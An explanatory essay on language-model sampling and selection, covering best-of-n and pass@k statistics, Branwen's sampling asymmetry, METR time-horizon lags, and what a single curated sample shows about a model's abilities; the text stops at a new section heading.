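# Do the best selected samples of one language model predict the typical output of later ones?

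## Sampling, selection and the two claims

A language model is a computer program that takes a piece of text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece. Software then picks the continuation partly at random, so the same request produces a different answer on each run, and some answers are much better than others. People who want to show off a model are therefore tempted to run it several times and show the best result. People make two general claims about these selected samples. The first is that a good sample proves the model has an ability, while bad samples don't prove it lacks that ability. The second is that the typical outputs of the next generation of models will be as good as the hand-picked outputs of the current one. People use both claims to argue about what current models can do and what future ones will do, usually without saying how many outputs were discarded or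 who chose the ones shown.

### How a language model produces text

A language model produces text in *tokens*, which are short words, parts of longer words, or punctuation marks. GPT-3, which OpenAI announced in 2020, has about 51,000 of them. Given a *prompt*, the text that the user supplies, the model computes a score for every token, and a formula turns the scores into probabilities. A separate routine uses those probabilities to draw one token at random, adds it to the text, and feeds the result back into the model. Repeating this a few hundred times produces a page. The random drawing is called *sampling*, and the finished output is a sample. An unlucky draw in the first sentence can make the rest of the text worse, because each new token depends on the text before it.

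A setting called *temperature* controls how adventurous the drawing is. If token *i* has score z_i, its probability at temperature T is

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T).

A temperature of T = 1 leaves the model's probabilities unchanged. If there are only two possible tokens, with probabilities of 80% and 20%, lowering the temperature to 0.5 changes these to about 94% and 6%, while raising it to 2 changes them to about 67% and 33%. Near zero, the routine picks the most likely token almost every time, so repeated runs hardly differ. Users can also cut off the least likely tokens. *Nucleus sampling*, for example, keeps the most likely tokens until their probabilities add up to a chosen total, such as 95%, and discards the rest. A report of what GPT-3 wrote in an experiment is therefore incomplete without the prompt, the temperature and the cut-off.

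A model that has learned only to predict text is a *base model*. GPT-2 (2019) and the original GPT-3 were base models, with 1.5 billion and 175 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers set during training) respectively. A base model continues a document as similar documents tend to continue, whether or not that is what the user wanted. *Preface to Simulacra and Simulators*, an introduction to the collected essays of Janus, a pseudonymous early experimenter with GPT-3, describes the commercial difficulty of writing a document whose most plausible continuation is, for instance, a bug-free program with exactly the features one needs. To address this, developers introduced *post-training*, the further training of a base model on chosen examples, human preferences or checked answers. The successors that most people have used, from the ChatGPT series onward, are post-trained.

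A *latent capability* is an ability that a model has but does not show under the prompt and settings in use. *Elicitation* is the effort to bring it out with better prompts, settings, tools or further training. According to the *Preface*, Janus found that GPT-3 sorted lists of numbers better when the prompt looked like a demonstration of Python's sorting function from an online tutorial. The model's parameters were unchanged, so the improvement came from the prompt alone.

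### Picking a winner

A *curated sample* is an output that someone chose to show over others. This selection often leaves no record. Many people first met GPT-3 through AI Dungeon, a text-adventure game that did not save the versions a player rejected or edited, so even a full transcript showed readers only the impressive results. A contributor to the forum discussion *Replicating the replication crisis with GPT-3?* complained about this and argued that disclosure only partly helps, because telling readers that just 30% of completions were correct has less effect than making them read the other 70%. The contributor's remedy was to mark every reroll and print some of the failures.

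*Best-of-n* is the best of a known number, n, of outputs to the same prompt, as judged by a *selector*, which can be a person, a test suite, a proof checker or another model. Even a small n makes a large difference. Whitaker (2024), in *More=Better?*, imagined two image generators built on an identical model, one of which shows its only attempt while the other makes four and shows the best. Viewers would prefer the second system's picture 80% of the time, because each of the five pictures is equally likely to be the viewer's favourite and the second system made four of them. This assumes that the selector and the viewer have the same taste; the advantage shrinks where they disagree.

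Curation can also happen partway through a text. Janus built a tool called Loom, which generates several continuations of a passage, lets the user keep one, and branches again from there. Someone who picks one of five continuations ten times reads only fifty short passages, but the result is one of 5^10, or nearly ten million, possible paths. This can be far more selective than choosing the best of fifty complete texts, although picking the best continuation at each step does not guarantee the best path overall.

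*Typical output*, by contrast, is what a model gives on one unselected attempt. Strictly, it means the output of median quality, which is a convenient definition because a judge who can rank texts but not score them can still find the middle one. The *screening ratio* relates typical output to curated output by measuring how many outputs someone must read to find one worth showing. If one poem in fifty is worth showing, the ratio is 1:50. It depends on the reader's standards as much as on the model.

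Tasks that a machine can check allow sharper measures. *Pass@1* is the share of tasks a model solves in one attempt, and *pass@k* is the share it solves at least once in k attempts. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, used these measures to test Codex, a GPT model that OpenAI had trained further on public computer code. They wrote 164 small programming problems by hand, each with automatic tests, and counted a problem as solved when a program passed all its tests. The largest Codex model, with 12 billion parameters, solved 28.8% of the problems in one attempt and 70.2% when given a hundred attempts at each.

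The gap looks less mysterious one problem at a time. If a single attempt succeeds with probability p, and attempts are independent, at least one of k succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k. Chen and colleagues printed three example problems on which p was 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005. Ten attempts lift the second to about 84%, and a hundred lift the third to about 39%. In practice p is unknown, and plugging a measured success rate into the formula gives answers that are too low on average, because the curve flattens as p grows and errors in the two directions do not cancel. The researchers instead drew n = 200 samples for each problem, counted the number c that were correct, and averaged

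1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

over the problems, where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The fraction is the chance that k samples picked from the 200 would all be wrong.

The best sampling temperature depends on how many tries the model gets. For a smaller version of Codex, with 679 million parameters, it was 0.2 for pass@1 and 0.8 for pass@100. Variety helps with a hundred tries because only one has to succeed. Showing a model's best output and testing its ordinary performance may therefore call for different settings, and someone who samples at a high temperature to find an exceptional output will also see more bad ones than an everyday user would.

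Chen and colleagues point out that pass@k amounts to best-of-k with an oracle that selects whichever program passes the tests. Weaker selectors do much worse. Codex-S, a 12-billion-parameter version with extra training on correct standalone functions, solved 37.7% of the problems with one sample. With a hundred samples per problem, it solved 77.5% when the researchers used the tests to select a program, and 44.5% when they took the sample with the highest average log-probability per token. For roughly two in five of the problems that had a correct sample, selecting by log-probability picked a program that failed.

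This last kind of selection has caused some confusion because OpenAI's interface to GPT-3 called it "best of". The setting generated several completions and returned the one with the highest total likelihood according to the model, without any person or test judging their quality. Every added token lowers the total, so this method favours short answers. Chen and colleagues found that ranking programs by total likelihood could do slightly worse than picking at random, although ranking by average likelihood per token helped. In fiction and poetry, the likeliest text is often repetitive, or a famous poem that the model has memorised. In 2020, then, "the best of twenty" could mean that somebody had read twenty poems and liked one, or that a machine had kept the likeliest of twenty. The selected poem is evidence about the best writing the model can produce only if a person chose it.

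### The sampling asymmetry

Gwern Branwen, an independent writer who published large collections of poetry generated by GPT-2 and GPT-3, made the first claim in a 2020 heading: "Sampling Can Prove The Presence Of Knowledge But Not The Absence". Branwen was responding to a series of posts in which critics presented GPT-3's blunders as proof of what it could not do. Branwen replied that a failure might come from a badly written prompt, too few examples or unsuitable sampling settings, and that what matters is whether any prompt works, even if a particular one fails.

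"Sampling" in that heading means the whole process of trying a model out, including the choice of prompts and settings as well as the random draw. The *sampling asymmetry* concerns statements of the form "there is some prompt, and some setting, under which this model does the task". One success proves such a statement, but no finite number of failures refutes it, because untried prompts always remain. Branwen wrote about knowledge, but the same logic applies to any ability.

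The sentence is probably modelled on a much older, famous remark by the Dutch computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra, that software testing shows the presence of bugs and never their absence. The remark is often quoted alone, but it originally concluded an argument about sampling. In *Notes on Structured Programming*, first dated August 1969, Dijkstra (1970) considers a circuit that multiplies two 27-bit numbers. There are 2^54 possible multiplications, and at some tens of microseconds each, trying them all would take more than 10,000 years. As long as the circuit is a black box, all anyone can do is "testing by sampling", which covers a negligible fraction of the cases and may miss whole classes of critical ones. Dijkstra concludes that program testing serves "to show the presence of bugs, but never to show their absence!" He repeated the point a few months later in *Concern for Correctness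 as a Guiding Principle for Program Composition* (1970), but conceded that testing shows the presence of bugs "very efficiently".

Taken literally, the remark is too strong. The newsletter essay *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* points out that a function with a finite set of inputs can be proved correct by trying every one. Dijkstra's multiplier is such a function, and the only obstacle is that the test would take 10,000 years. Language models can also be tested exhaustively in narrow cases. With a fixed prompt and the randomness switched off, a model has only one output, so reading it shows what the model does on that prompt. The asymmetry arises when a claim covers all the prompts that somebody might write.

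Branwen's version reverses Dijkstra's. Testing can reveal that a program fails but can't establish that it always works, whereas sampling can reveal that a language model succeeds but can't establish that it never does. The logical form is the same, but Branwen's claim may be weaker. A program that returns a wrong product has a bug, while a model can produce a right answer by chance, so even the positive half of Branwen's sentence needs conditions. Dijkstra's remedy does not carry over simply either. He wanted programmers to stop treating programs as black boxes and to reason from their internal structure, which was practical advice for people who had written the program themselves, but nobody wrote GPT-3's billions of parameters line by line.

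### The generational claim

Unlike the first claim, the second has no identifiable first author and circulates informally, in varying words. In plain terms, the claim is that *one model generation's curated samples match the next generation's typical output*. Branwen's estimate that GPT-3 had a far better screening ratio for poetry than GPT-2 is an early example of the kind of evidence that leads people to believe it.

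The claim is too vague to test, mainly because it doesn't specify n, the number of outputs from which the best is selected. The best of three outputs is a modest target for a later model, but the best of ten thousand may be out of reach. The claim also doesn't specify the selector, and a comparison is fair only if the same judge, or an equally demanding one, assesses both the old selected outputs and the new unselected ones. The term "generation" is loose too. GPT-3 was more than a hundred times the size of GPT-2, but Codex had no more parameters than the 12-billion-parameter GPT model that Chen and colleagues tested beside it. That GPT model solved none of their problems in one attempt. Whether further training on code makes a new generation is a matter of convention, and a careless advocate of the claim can choose the convention after seeing the results.

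With those details fixed, the claim still has three readings. On the *immediate* reading, the next generation's typical output matches the best selected samples of the one before. This is the boldest version and the easiest to refute, since one release that falls short is a counterexample. On the *eventual* reading, some later generation's typical output matches them. A match would confirm this version, but it is hard to refute without a deadline, because its defender can always ask for one more release. On the *task-bound* reading, the pattern holds for some tasks and fails for others, so it might hold for short programs but not for novels. This claim is more modest and perhaps more useful, provided that its defender names the tasks beforehand. A defender who chooses the tasks after seeing where the new model did well is selecting favorable evidence, much like someone who shows only a model's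 best samples.

The sampling asymmetry is a rule of inference about a single model, and whether it holds doesn't depend on anyone training another. The generational claim describes a trend across several models. People often treat the two as one claim, reasoning that a curated sample reveals a latent capability and that the next round of training will make that capability typical. The second step is an extra hypothesis about what training does.

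Either claim can be true when the other is false. Suppose a base model writes one superb sonnet in a thousand attempts, and its successor, post-trained for customer service, writes only doggerel. The sonnet showed what the first model could do but was a poor guide to the successor's typical output. Now suppose a model answers a quiz at random, with four options for each question. Someone who keeps the best of twenty attempts at each question will have a right answer more than 99% of the time, but those answers show no knowledge of the subject. If the next model has learned the subject and gets nearly every question right on the first attempt, its typical output will match those selected answers, as forecast.

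## How far a new model must improve to match its predecessor's best samples

For a fixed n and judge, the best of a model's n outputs is better than its typical output by some amount. For the old model's best samples to predict the next model's typical output, typical output must improve by that amount from one model to the next. The size of this gap depends on how much the old model's outputs vary and, when answers are graded pass or fail, on whether the failures are spread evenly across tasks.

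### Quality in degrees

Suppose a judge scores every poem that a model writes in reply to one prompt, and the scores follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, with mean μ and standard deviation σ. (The standard deviation measures spread: about two thirds of the scores lie within one standard deviation of the mean.) If the poems are independent draws, the expected score of the best of n is

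μ + e_n σ,

where e_n depends only on n. The mean and the median of a bell curve coincide, so μ is also the score of the typical poem, and e_n is the number of standard deviations by which the next model's average must rise.

| Best of | Required rise in the average (standard deviations) | How often one new poem would then beat one old poem |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 66% |
| 10 | 1.54 | 86% |
| 100 | 2.51 | 96% |
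| 1,000 | 3.24 | 99% |

The last column assumes that both models' scores have the same spread. Even the best of ten is a demanding target, since a rise of 1.54 standard deviations would put the new model's typical poem above about 94% of the old model's poems. Each further tenfold increase in the number of poems raises the target by less. Going from ten to a hundred adds 0.97 standard deviations, and going from a hundred to a thousand adds 0.73.

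In absolute terms, the target depends just as much on the standard deviation, σ. If a model's poems average 5 out of 10 and σ is 1, the best of ten will score about 6.5. If σ is 0.3, the best will score about 5.5, and the next model will need only a modest improvement to match it. An erratic model's best samples are therefore harder to match than those of a consistent model with the same average.

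The bell curve is a doubtful assumption for poems. If most of a model's poems are mediocre and a few are superb, the best of many will be further above the mean than a bell curve predicts. Under an exponential distribution, which has a long upper tail, the expected best of ten is 1.93 standard deviations above the mean and the best of a hundred is 4.19. An imperfect selector reduces the gain. If scores are normal and the selector's scores have a correlation of r with the judge's, the expected gain is r times e_n. At r = 0.5, picking a favourite from a hundred poems gains about 1.25 standard deviations in the judge's scores, less than a perfect selector gains from ten.

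### Pass or fail

On a task with automatic tests, the next model's first-try success rate must equal the old model's pass@n. That rate is 1 − (1 − p)^n, where p is the old model's success rate on one attempt. If p is 5%, the next model must reach 40% for n = 10 and more than 99% for n = 100.

This treats every task as equally hard. Suppose instead that p is 10% on half of the tasks and zero on the other half. The average success rate for single attempts is still 5%, so it doesn't distinguish the two cases. But ten attempts now solve 65% of the solvable half, or 33% of all tasks. A hundred attempts solve practically all of that half, or 50% of all tasks, and further attempts can't raise the total above 50%.

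For a given average success rate, unequal difficulty always lowers the best-of-n rate, because 1 − (1 − p)^n rises steeply when p, the chance of solving a task in one attempt, is small and then flattens. In the extreme case, a model solves 5% of the tasks every time and never solves the rest, so n attempts solve no more tasks than one. A model with an average success rate of 5% can therefore have any best-of-ten rate between 5% and 40%. If all the problems had been equally hard for the largest Codex model, its 28.8% success rate on one attempt would have implied about 97% on ten, but Chen and colleagues measured 70.2% on a hundred.

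An average success rate thus hides the tasks that the old model would never solve, however many attempts it had. Because of these tasks, the total score that a successor has to reach is lower than the simple formula suggests, which makes the generational claim easier to satisfy. But a successor can reach that total by solving different tasks. In the half-and-half example, a new model might solve a third of all tasks on its first try, all of them from the half that the old model could never solve. It would match the old best-of-ten score while failing every task that the old model could sometimes solve. Anyone who reports a match should say whether it holds for the total or for each task.

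### Estimating the target from samples

The new model's target is its predecessor's pass@k, which has to be estimated from samples. Running the predecessor k times on each problem and counting the problems with at least one success gives an estimate that is right on average but noisy. Chen and colleagues reduce that noise with an estimator that uses 200 samples per problem.

If c = 1 of the n = 200 programs sampled for a problem is correct, and k = 100, a random 100 of the programs will include the correct one half the time. The estimator, 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k), therefore gives 50%. The shortcut of putting the measured rate of 0.5% into 1 − (1 − p)^k gives 39%. If the true p is 0.5%, the shortcut is right in this case and the estimator is too high. But a model with that p will produce no correct program in about 37% of such experiments, and then both methods give zero. Averaged over all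 possible counts of correct programs, the estimator gives the true value of 39%, while the shortcut gives only about 33%.

Chen and colleagues prove that this holds for any p. The number of correct samples, c, follows a binomial distribution, so the average of the estimator's fraction is

Σ_i [C(n − i, k) / C(n, k)] · C(n, i) p^i (1 − p)^(n − i).

Here C(n − i, k) · C(n, i) / C(n, k) equals C(n − k, i). Taking (1 − p)^k outside the sum leaves

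(1 − p)^k · Σ_i C(n − k, i) p^i (1 − p)^(n − k − i),

and the remaining sum is 1, because it adds up all the probabilities of a binomial distribution with n − k trials. The fraction therefore averages (1 − p)^k, which is the chance that k fresh attempts would all fail.

The researchers apply the formula to each problem before averaging, so they do not have to assume that problems are equally hard. In the half-and-half example, the formula would give 33% and 50% on average. It cannot estimate results for more attempts than the n samples drawn, and predictions beyond that point rely on scaling laws for pass rates. It also cannot distinguish an impossible problem from a very hard one. A problem with no success in 200 samples gets an estimate of zero, although with a p as high as 1.5%, all 200 samples would fail about one time in twenty.

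### From success rates to months

To convert the required improvement into a waiting time, we need a measure that has risen steadily from model to model. METR, a research non-profit, provides one for *AI agents*, which are language models that use tools and work through a task in many steps. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes METR's method. The researchers estimate how long skilled people need for each of a set of software tasks, mostly by timing them, and then fit a curve to an agent's success rate against that time. The *50% time horizon* is the task length, in human time, at which the curve predicts the agent will succeed half the time. It measures how hard a task is, not how long the agent works.

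The horizon has grown roughly exponentially, so a ratio of task lengths can be converted into doublings and then into months. The lags below are new calculations from published curves, not results reported by METR or anyone else. They compare a new model's single attempt with the old model's best of ten, as picked by METR's automatic scoring. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, ten attempts include a success half the time when (1 − p)^10 = 1/2, which makes p about 6.7%. The lag therefore depends on how much longer than the old model's 50% horizon a task can be before a single attempt's chance of success drops to 6.7%.

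Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford, proposed a very simple curve in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025). Ord supposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute of human working time, much as a radioactive atom has a constant chance of decaying. One reason to expect this is that a long task may be a chain of small steps, any of which can ruin the whole. If h is the 50% horizon, the success rate on a task of length t is then

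S(t) = 2^(−t/h).

Doubling the length of a task squares the success rate, so an agent that succeeds on half of all one-day tasks succeeds on a quarter of two-day tasks. The length at which success falls to p is ln(p)/ln(q) times the length at which it falls to q. Ord used this to predict that the 80% horizon would be 0.32 times the 50% horizon. The measured ratio for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model at the time, was about 0.25, and Ord considered the difference within the margin of error.

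With p = 6.7% and q = 50%, the formula shows that the best of ten attempts reaches tasks 3.9 times as long as a single attempt does. To match that in a single attempt, a new model needs a horizon that has doubled almost twice. This takes about 14 months at METR's original doubling time of seven months, which Ord used. The horizons of more recent models have grown faster, and at a doubling time of four months the lag is about eight months.

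Claude Opus 4.5 gives a very different answer. When METR added this Anthropic model in December 2025, using its original suite of tasks, it published a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes. A constant failure rate would have put the 80% horizon at 93 minutes. METR itself fits a logistic curve,

S(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β),

in which a larger β means a steeper fall. The two published horizons fix β at ln 4 / ln(289/27), or about 0.58. The odds against success at p = 6.7% are 13.9 to 1, so the best of ten reaches tasks 13.9^(1/β), or about 90, times as long as the 50% horizon. That is 6.5 doublings, or 26 months.

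The gap between 8 and 26 months comes partly from the data and partly from the choice of curve. The *Weibull curve*, 2^(−(t/h)^κ), can be used to separate these two effects. It reduces to Ord's model when κ = 1, and when κ = 0.48 it passes through the same two Opus 4.5 horizons as the logistic curve.

| Curve | Reach of best of 10 | Lag | Reach of best of 100 | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant failure rate | 3.9 times the 50% horizon | 8 months | 7.2 times | 11 months |
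| Weibull, through Opus 4.5's horizons | 17 times | 16 months | 62 times | 24 months |
| Logistic, through Opus 4.5's horizons | 90 times | 26 months | 4,900 times | 49 months |

Replacing the constant rate with the flatter curve needed to fit Opus 4.5's horizons doubles the lag. The other ten months come from a guess about very long tasks, where the logistic curve falls more slowly than the Weibull curve. Ninety times 4 hours 49 minutes is more than 430 hours of skilled work, but METR considers any measurement above 16 hours unreliable, even on its current, larger suite. The best-of-100 figure, about twelve years of full-time work, is even more fanciful.

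The 50% horizon is uncertain. METR's 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.5 ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. With the 80% horizon held at 27 minutes, the two ends of that interval give logistic lags of 15 and 42 months. Opus 4.5 also had an unusually large gap between its 50% and 80% horizons. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the measure, reported 80% horizons that were a quarter to a sixth of 50% horizons, which give logistic lags of 15 to 20 months. METR's later work has not made such extrapolation easier. In the full title of METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues add that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

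### Tasks of the same length are not equally hard

A more serious weakness of all the lags so far is that they apply the average success rate at each task length to every task of that length, which is the mistake shown by the half-and-half example. METR reported a 50% horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes for GPT-5. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, the model succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it really cannot do the tasks it always failed, more attempts cannot raise its success rate on the whole group much above two thirds. If all the tasks had been equally hard for it, it would have solved 99.9% of them at least once in ten attempts.

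Other models show the same pattern as GPT-5. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's results for 26 models on 228 tasks. In 83% of the sets of repeated runs, the runs either all succeeded or all failed. That share would have been about 60% if task length alone had determined the chance of success and runs had been independent. Because a model usually gets the same result when it repeats a task, taking the best of ten attempts improves on a single attempt much less than the simple formula implies.

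If a model either always solves a given task or never does, ten attempts solve no more tasks than one, and the lag is zero. The logistic curve for Opus 4.5 is therefore compatible with any lag from zero to 26 months, depending on how much tasks of the same length vary in difficulty.

Ord had noted part of this difficulty in a footnote to the 2025 paper. If some tasks are harder per minute than others, a constant failure rate on each task will look, in aggregate, like a rate that declines as tasks get longer, because the easy tasks keep the average success rate up at long lengths. In February 2026, Ord nevertheless withdrew the constant rate in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. A new analysis had fitted Weibull curves to METR's data and found κ below 1 for every model, typically around 0.6. Ord took this to mean that agents become less likely to fail the further they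 get.

Zhao (2026) showed in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that the curves cannot support this conclusion. Any logistic curve with β of 1 or less, or any Weibull curve with κ of 1 or less, could come from a mixture of tasks that each have a constant failure rate. Under a broader model of how tasks differ, the same curve could come from failure rates that rise as a task goes on. More single runs would not distinguish between these explanations, however precisely they measured the curve. Repeated runs of the same task can help, because they show how often an agent that succeeded once succeeds again.

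In Zhao's model, the chance that r runs of a task of length t all succeed equals the chance that one run succeeds on a task r^θ times as long. When θ is zero, a task that an agent solves once it solves always. Larger values mean that repeated runs disagree more often. Zhao did not calculate best-of-n lags, but the formula supplies what the earlier calculations lacked. The chance that at least one of ten runs succeeds is

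Σ (−1)^(r+1) C(10, r) S(r^θ t), summed over r from 1 to 10.

Zhao's median estimate of θ for the most capable models was 0.39 on METR's original suite and 0.52 on the larger one. With these values and Opus 4.5's logistic curve as S, the best of ten attempts reaches tasks only 1.8 or 2.2 times as long as a single attempt does. This is about one doubling, or four to five months of progress. These tasks take people roughly 9 to 11 hours, which is within the range METR considers measurable.

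These shorter lags deserve more trust than 8 or 26 months because they account for how often repeated runs agree, but they are still uncertain. Zhao's method assumes that runs of the same task are independent once its difficulty is given. Runs launched together may share a technical fault, which would make them agree for reasons other than difficulty and make the lag look too short. Zhao tested for this and found no clear sign of it, but the test had little power. The method also assumes that difficulty varies as much among short tasks as among long ones. On the larger suite, the estimates depend on the source of the human times. When Zhao used only tasks that people had been timed completing, the median θ over all eligible models was 0.78, compared with 0.66 for the full set. A θ of 0.78 would lengthen the lag to about seven months.

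Doubling a model's time horizon does not always represent the same amount of progress. Nguyen and Fithian estimated how hard each task was for the models and found that difficulty hardly rises between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and tasks that take 30, although it rises fairly steadily elsewhere. Improving from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than improving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, even though both are tenfold increases. Opus 4.5's 80% horizon of 27 minutes is near the end of that flat stretch, where a small change in the success rate can move the horizon a long way. For the strongest models, however, Nguyen and Fithian obtained nearly the same success curves whether or not they allowed for the flat stretch.

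## What one good sample shows about a model

A test suite can establish that an output succeeded. A poem or a clever answer that someone posts online has usually passed no such test, and before it can count as evidence of an ability, one has to ask where its merits came from. The positive half of the sampling asymmetry, the claim that one good sample proves an ability present, rests on an argument with four premises:

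1. The output is good.
2. Neither the prompt nor a text in the training data supplied what is good about it.
3. A process without the ability would have been very unlikely to produce it.
4. The selector did not supply it by choosing.

If all four hold, the argument concludes, the model has the ability.

### The output and its sources

An output can be good in one respect and bad in another. In a 2020 forum discussion, a user of AI Dungeon described asking GPT-3 how many cookies there are on four plates with two cookies on each. Most of the answers were four, or a list of possible numbers. After about twenty tries, GPT-3 answered, "There are 4 cookies, so the answer is 8." Someone who checks only the number will count this as a success at arithmetic, even though the reasoning is nonsense.

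A model can answer correctly because the prompt supplied the answer or because it guessed well. The philosophers Harding and Sharadin, whose definition of capability *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) takes up, give an example of each. In the first, a prompt tells the model to reply 57 to any question, and then asks for the sum of 23 and 34. The reply, 57, is correct, but it is no evidence that the model can add. In the second, the prompt tells the model to reply with a random number between 50 and 60 instead, and it happens to pick 57. Small changes to the prompt expose both cases. If 23 is changed to 24, a model that adds will answer 58, while the first model will still reply 57. If the plus sign is changed to the word "plus", a model that adds will repeat its answer, while the second model will probably give another number.

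Real prompts usually contribute less than this, but they do contribute. When GPT-3 kept drifting from the literary parodies Branwen wanted, Branwen wrote the first two or three sentences of one, and GPT-3 continued in the same style. The style of such a parody therefore comes partly from the person who wrote its opening.

A good sample can also come from the training data, which is harder to notice. Branwen tried to get new versions of Lewis Carroll's nonsense poem "Jabberwocky" from GPT-3 and failed under every setting. Even after Branwen inserted lines in which the hero's sword bounced off the monster and the monster won, GPT-3 went back to reproducing chunks of the original. A reader who had never heard of Carroll would have taken the output for a work of genius by GPT-3.

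McCoy, Smolensky and colleagues (2021), in *How much do language models copy from their training data?*, measured how common such copying was in GPT-2 and three smaller models. They gave the models openings from real documents, let them write about a thousand words each, and searched the training data and the preceding text for every sequence of words in the result. As a baseline, they did the same with the human text that had followed each opening. Short sequences were less often new in the models' text than in the human text. In the models trained on Wikipedia, 2% to 3% of two-word sequences were new, against 6% in the human text, and 17% to 22% of three-word sequences were new, against 31%. Sequences longer than six words were more often new in the models' text. But several GPT-2 passages of more than 1,000 words appeared in full in the training data.

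Although a typical GPT-2 passage was therefore not a copy, the passages in a showcase aren't typical. McCoy and colleagues found that every change of sampling settings that made the text more original also lowered its quality, measured by how well another language model could predict it. This measure is crude, since repetitive text also scores well. But if it is even roughly right, someone who picks the most polished of a hundred outputs is more likely than chance to pick a copied one. The researchers also found that the passages copied at length tended to occur many times in the training data, as famous poems do.

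Counting new word sequences can miss copying, because changing every seventh word of a stolen poem would make all its seven-word sequences new. For most commercial models, outsiders can't run the search because the developers keep the training data private. They can still give a model the first half of a suspect text and see whether it completes the rest from memory. Harding and Sharadin cite researchers who found that GPT-4 had largely memorised a standard collection of cause-and-effect pairs they were using to test its causal reasoning.

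Another approach is to set a task whose wording cannot have appeared before. In *The unreasonable effectiveness of pattern matching*, Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas (2026) replaced most or all of the content words in a text with random nonsense, and language models recovered much of the meaning. One model translated "He dwushed a ghanc zawk" as "He dragged a spare chair". A model that only retrieved stored passages could not have found that sentence. The result is weaker evidence when the original is well known, since a model may recognise a famous passage from its grammar and remaining small words. It still shows that the copying objection has to be argued for each sample and can't be applied to all good outputs at once.

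### Chance and the Library of Babel

Branwen compared text generators to searchers in the Library of Babel, Jorge Luis Borges's fictional library of every possible book. A program that picks letters at random will eventually write a page of Shakespeare, after an astronomical number of failures. A *Markov chain*, which chooses each word by how often it followed the previous few words in a body of text, might need millions of attempts to write a coherent page, or hundreds of thousands if it considers more of the preceding words. A *character-level network*, a small neural network that writes one letter at a time, needed thousands in Branwen's experience. The smallest GPT-2 needed a few hundred, and GPT-3 needed about five. These counts are impressions, and the standard rises from a coherent page to a poem worth showing, so the later models' advantage is larger than the difference in counts.

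Every searcher on this list has a nonzero probability of producing a sonnet, but the probabilities differ. A sonnet of 600 characters, made from 26 letters and a space, is one of 27^600, or about 10^859, possible strings. English is commonly estimated to carry roughly one bit of information per letter, so about 2^600 of those strings, or 10^181, read as English. Random typing therefore produces 600 characters of English about once in 10^678 attempts, and a good sonnet even less often.

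Harding and Sharadin make the same point with an imaginary model that ignores its prompt and draws every token with equal probability. This model could produce any output that a language model has ever produced, but they hold that it would have hardly any abilities. So the claim that a good sample proves an ability has to mean that the model produces such samples at a rate well above a stated baseline.

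Random letters are too easy a baseline for a long text, since hardly anyone doubts that GPT-3 beats them. If a critic grants that GPT-3 writes fluent sentences but denies that it can sustain an argument, the relevant comparison is with an equally fluent generator that has no grasp of argument. It is hard to say how often that generator would produce a sound argument by luck.

A short answer's chance of being right by luck is easier to estimate, but also much higher. A contributor to the forum discussion about the cookies argued that if GPT-3 gives the sum of six and eight correctly in three tries out of ten, it must know something, since there are infinitely many wrong answers, but added that the argument is weaker if the model tends to reply with small numbers anyway. If it picked a number from 1 to 20 at random, it would be right at least three times in ten about 1% of the time, but at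 least once in ten about 40% of the time. Three correct answers in ten are therefore good evidence of knowledge, while one correct answer selected from ten is poor evidence, even though the reader sees the same answer in both cases.

### What the selector can add

Picking the best of n samples can make a rare kind of output at most n times as likely, because the chance of at least one success in n attempts is never more than n times the chance in one. In information theory, this means the selector adds at most log₂ n bits, which is less than 7 for the best of a hundred. The Loom user who picked one of five continuations ten times added at most about 23 bits. Getting 600 characters of English out of random typing would take about 2,250 bits, far more than a person can add by picking favourites, so most of what is good in a hand-picked poem came from the model, its training data or the prompt.

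But picking the right answer from four options takes only two bits of information, which a selector can easily supply. Suppose the model that answers a quiz at random fills in twenty answer sheets of ten questions each. The average sheet will have 2.5 correct answers, and the best of the twenty will usually have five or six. If the selector instead uses the answer key to pick the best of the twenty answers to each question, the assembled sheet will be perfect 97% of the time. The model guesses the same way in both cases, but the selector makes one choice in the first and ten in the second.

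We can calculate the effect on the evidence by comparing the guesser with a model that knows the subject and answers 90% of questions correctly. Suppose someone displays a correct answer to one question.

| Attempts at the question | Chance that the informed model has a correct answer to show | Chance that the guesser has one | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 25% | 3.6 |
| 5 | more than 99.9% | 76% | 1.3 |
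| 20 | more than 99.9% | 99.7% | 1.003 |

The ratio measures how strongly the displayed answer suggests knowledge rather than guessing. The answer provides useful evidence of knowledge after one attempt, but almost none after twenty. If the guesser were given new questions and only its first answer to each counted, its average would return to 2.5 out of ten.

What a good sample shows about a model depends on how the selector recognised it. The AI Dungeon user already knew that there were eight cookies and stopped when GPT-3 wrote eight. Someone who didn't know would probably have concluded that there were four. By contrast, someone who asks for a factor of a very long number can check each suggestion by division without already knowing a factor. If the fiftieth suggestion divides the number, and random guessing had no real chance of finding a factor so quickly, the model and the check have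 together found something the user didn't know. Test suites for programs work similarly, because people can often say what a program should do without being able to write it. If the tests are thorough enough to reject wrong programs, a program that passes them shows that the model has a usable, if unreliable, ability.

A selector can also work without a key or a test, for instance by taking the most common of twenty answers. On the quiz, the guesser's most common answer is still right 25% of the time, so any score reliably above that must come from the model.

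In all these calculations, n has to include everything the demonstrator tried. Someone who tests a model on thirty kinds of task, with four prompts for each, and shows the most impressive result has selected from at least 120 outputs, even if they ran the winning prompt only once.

### What it means to have a capability

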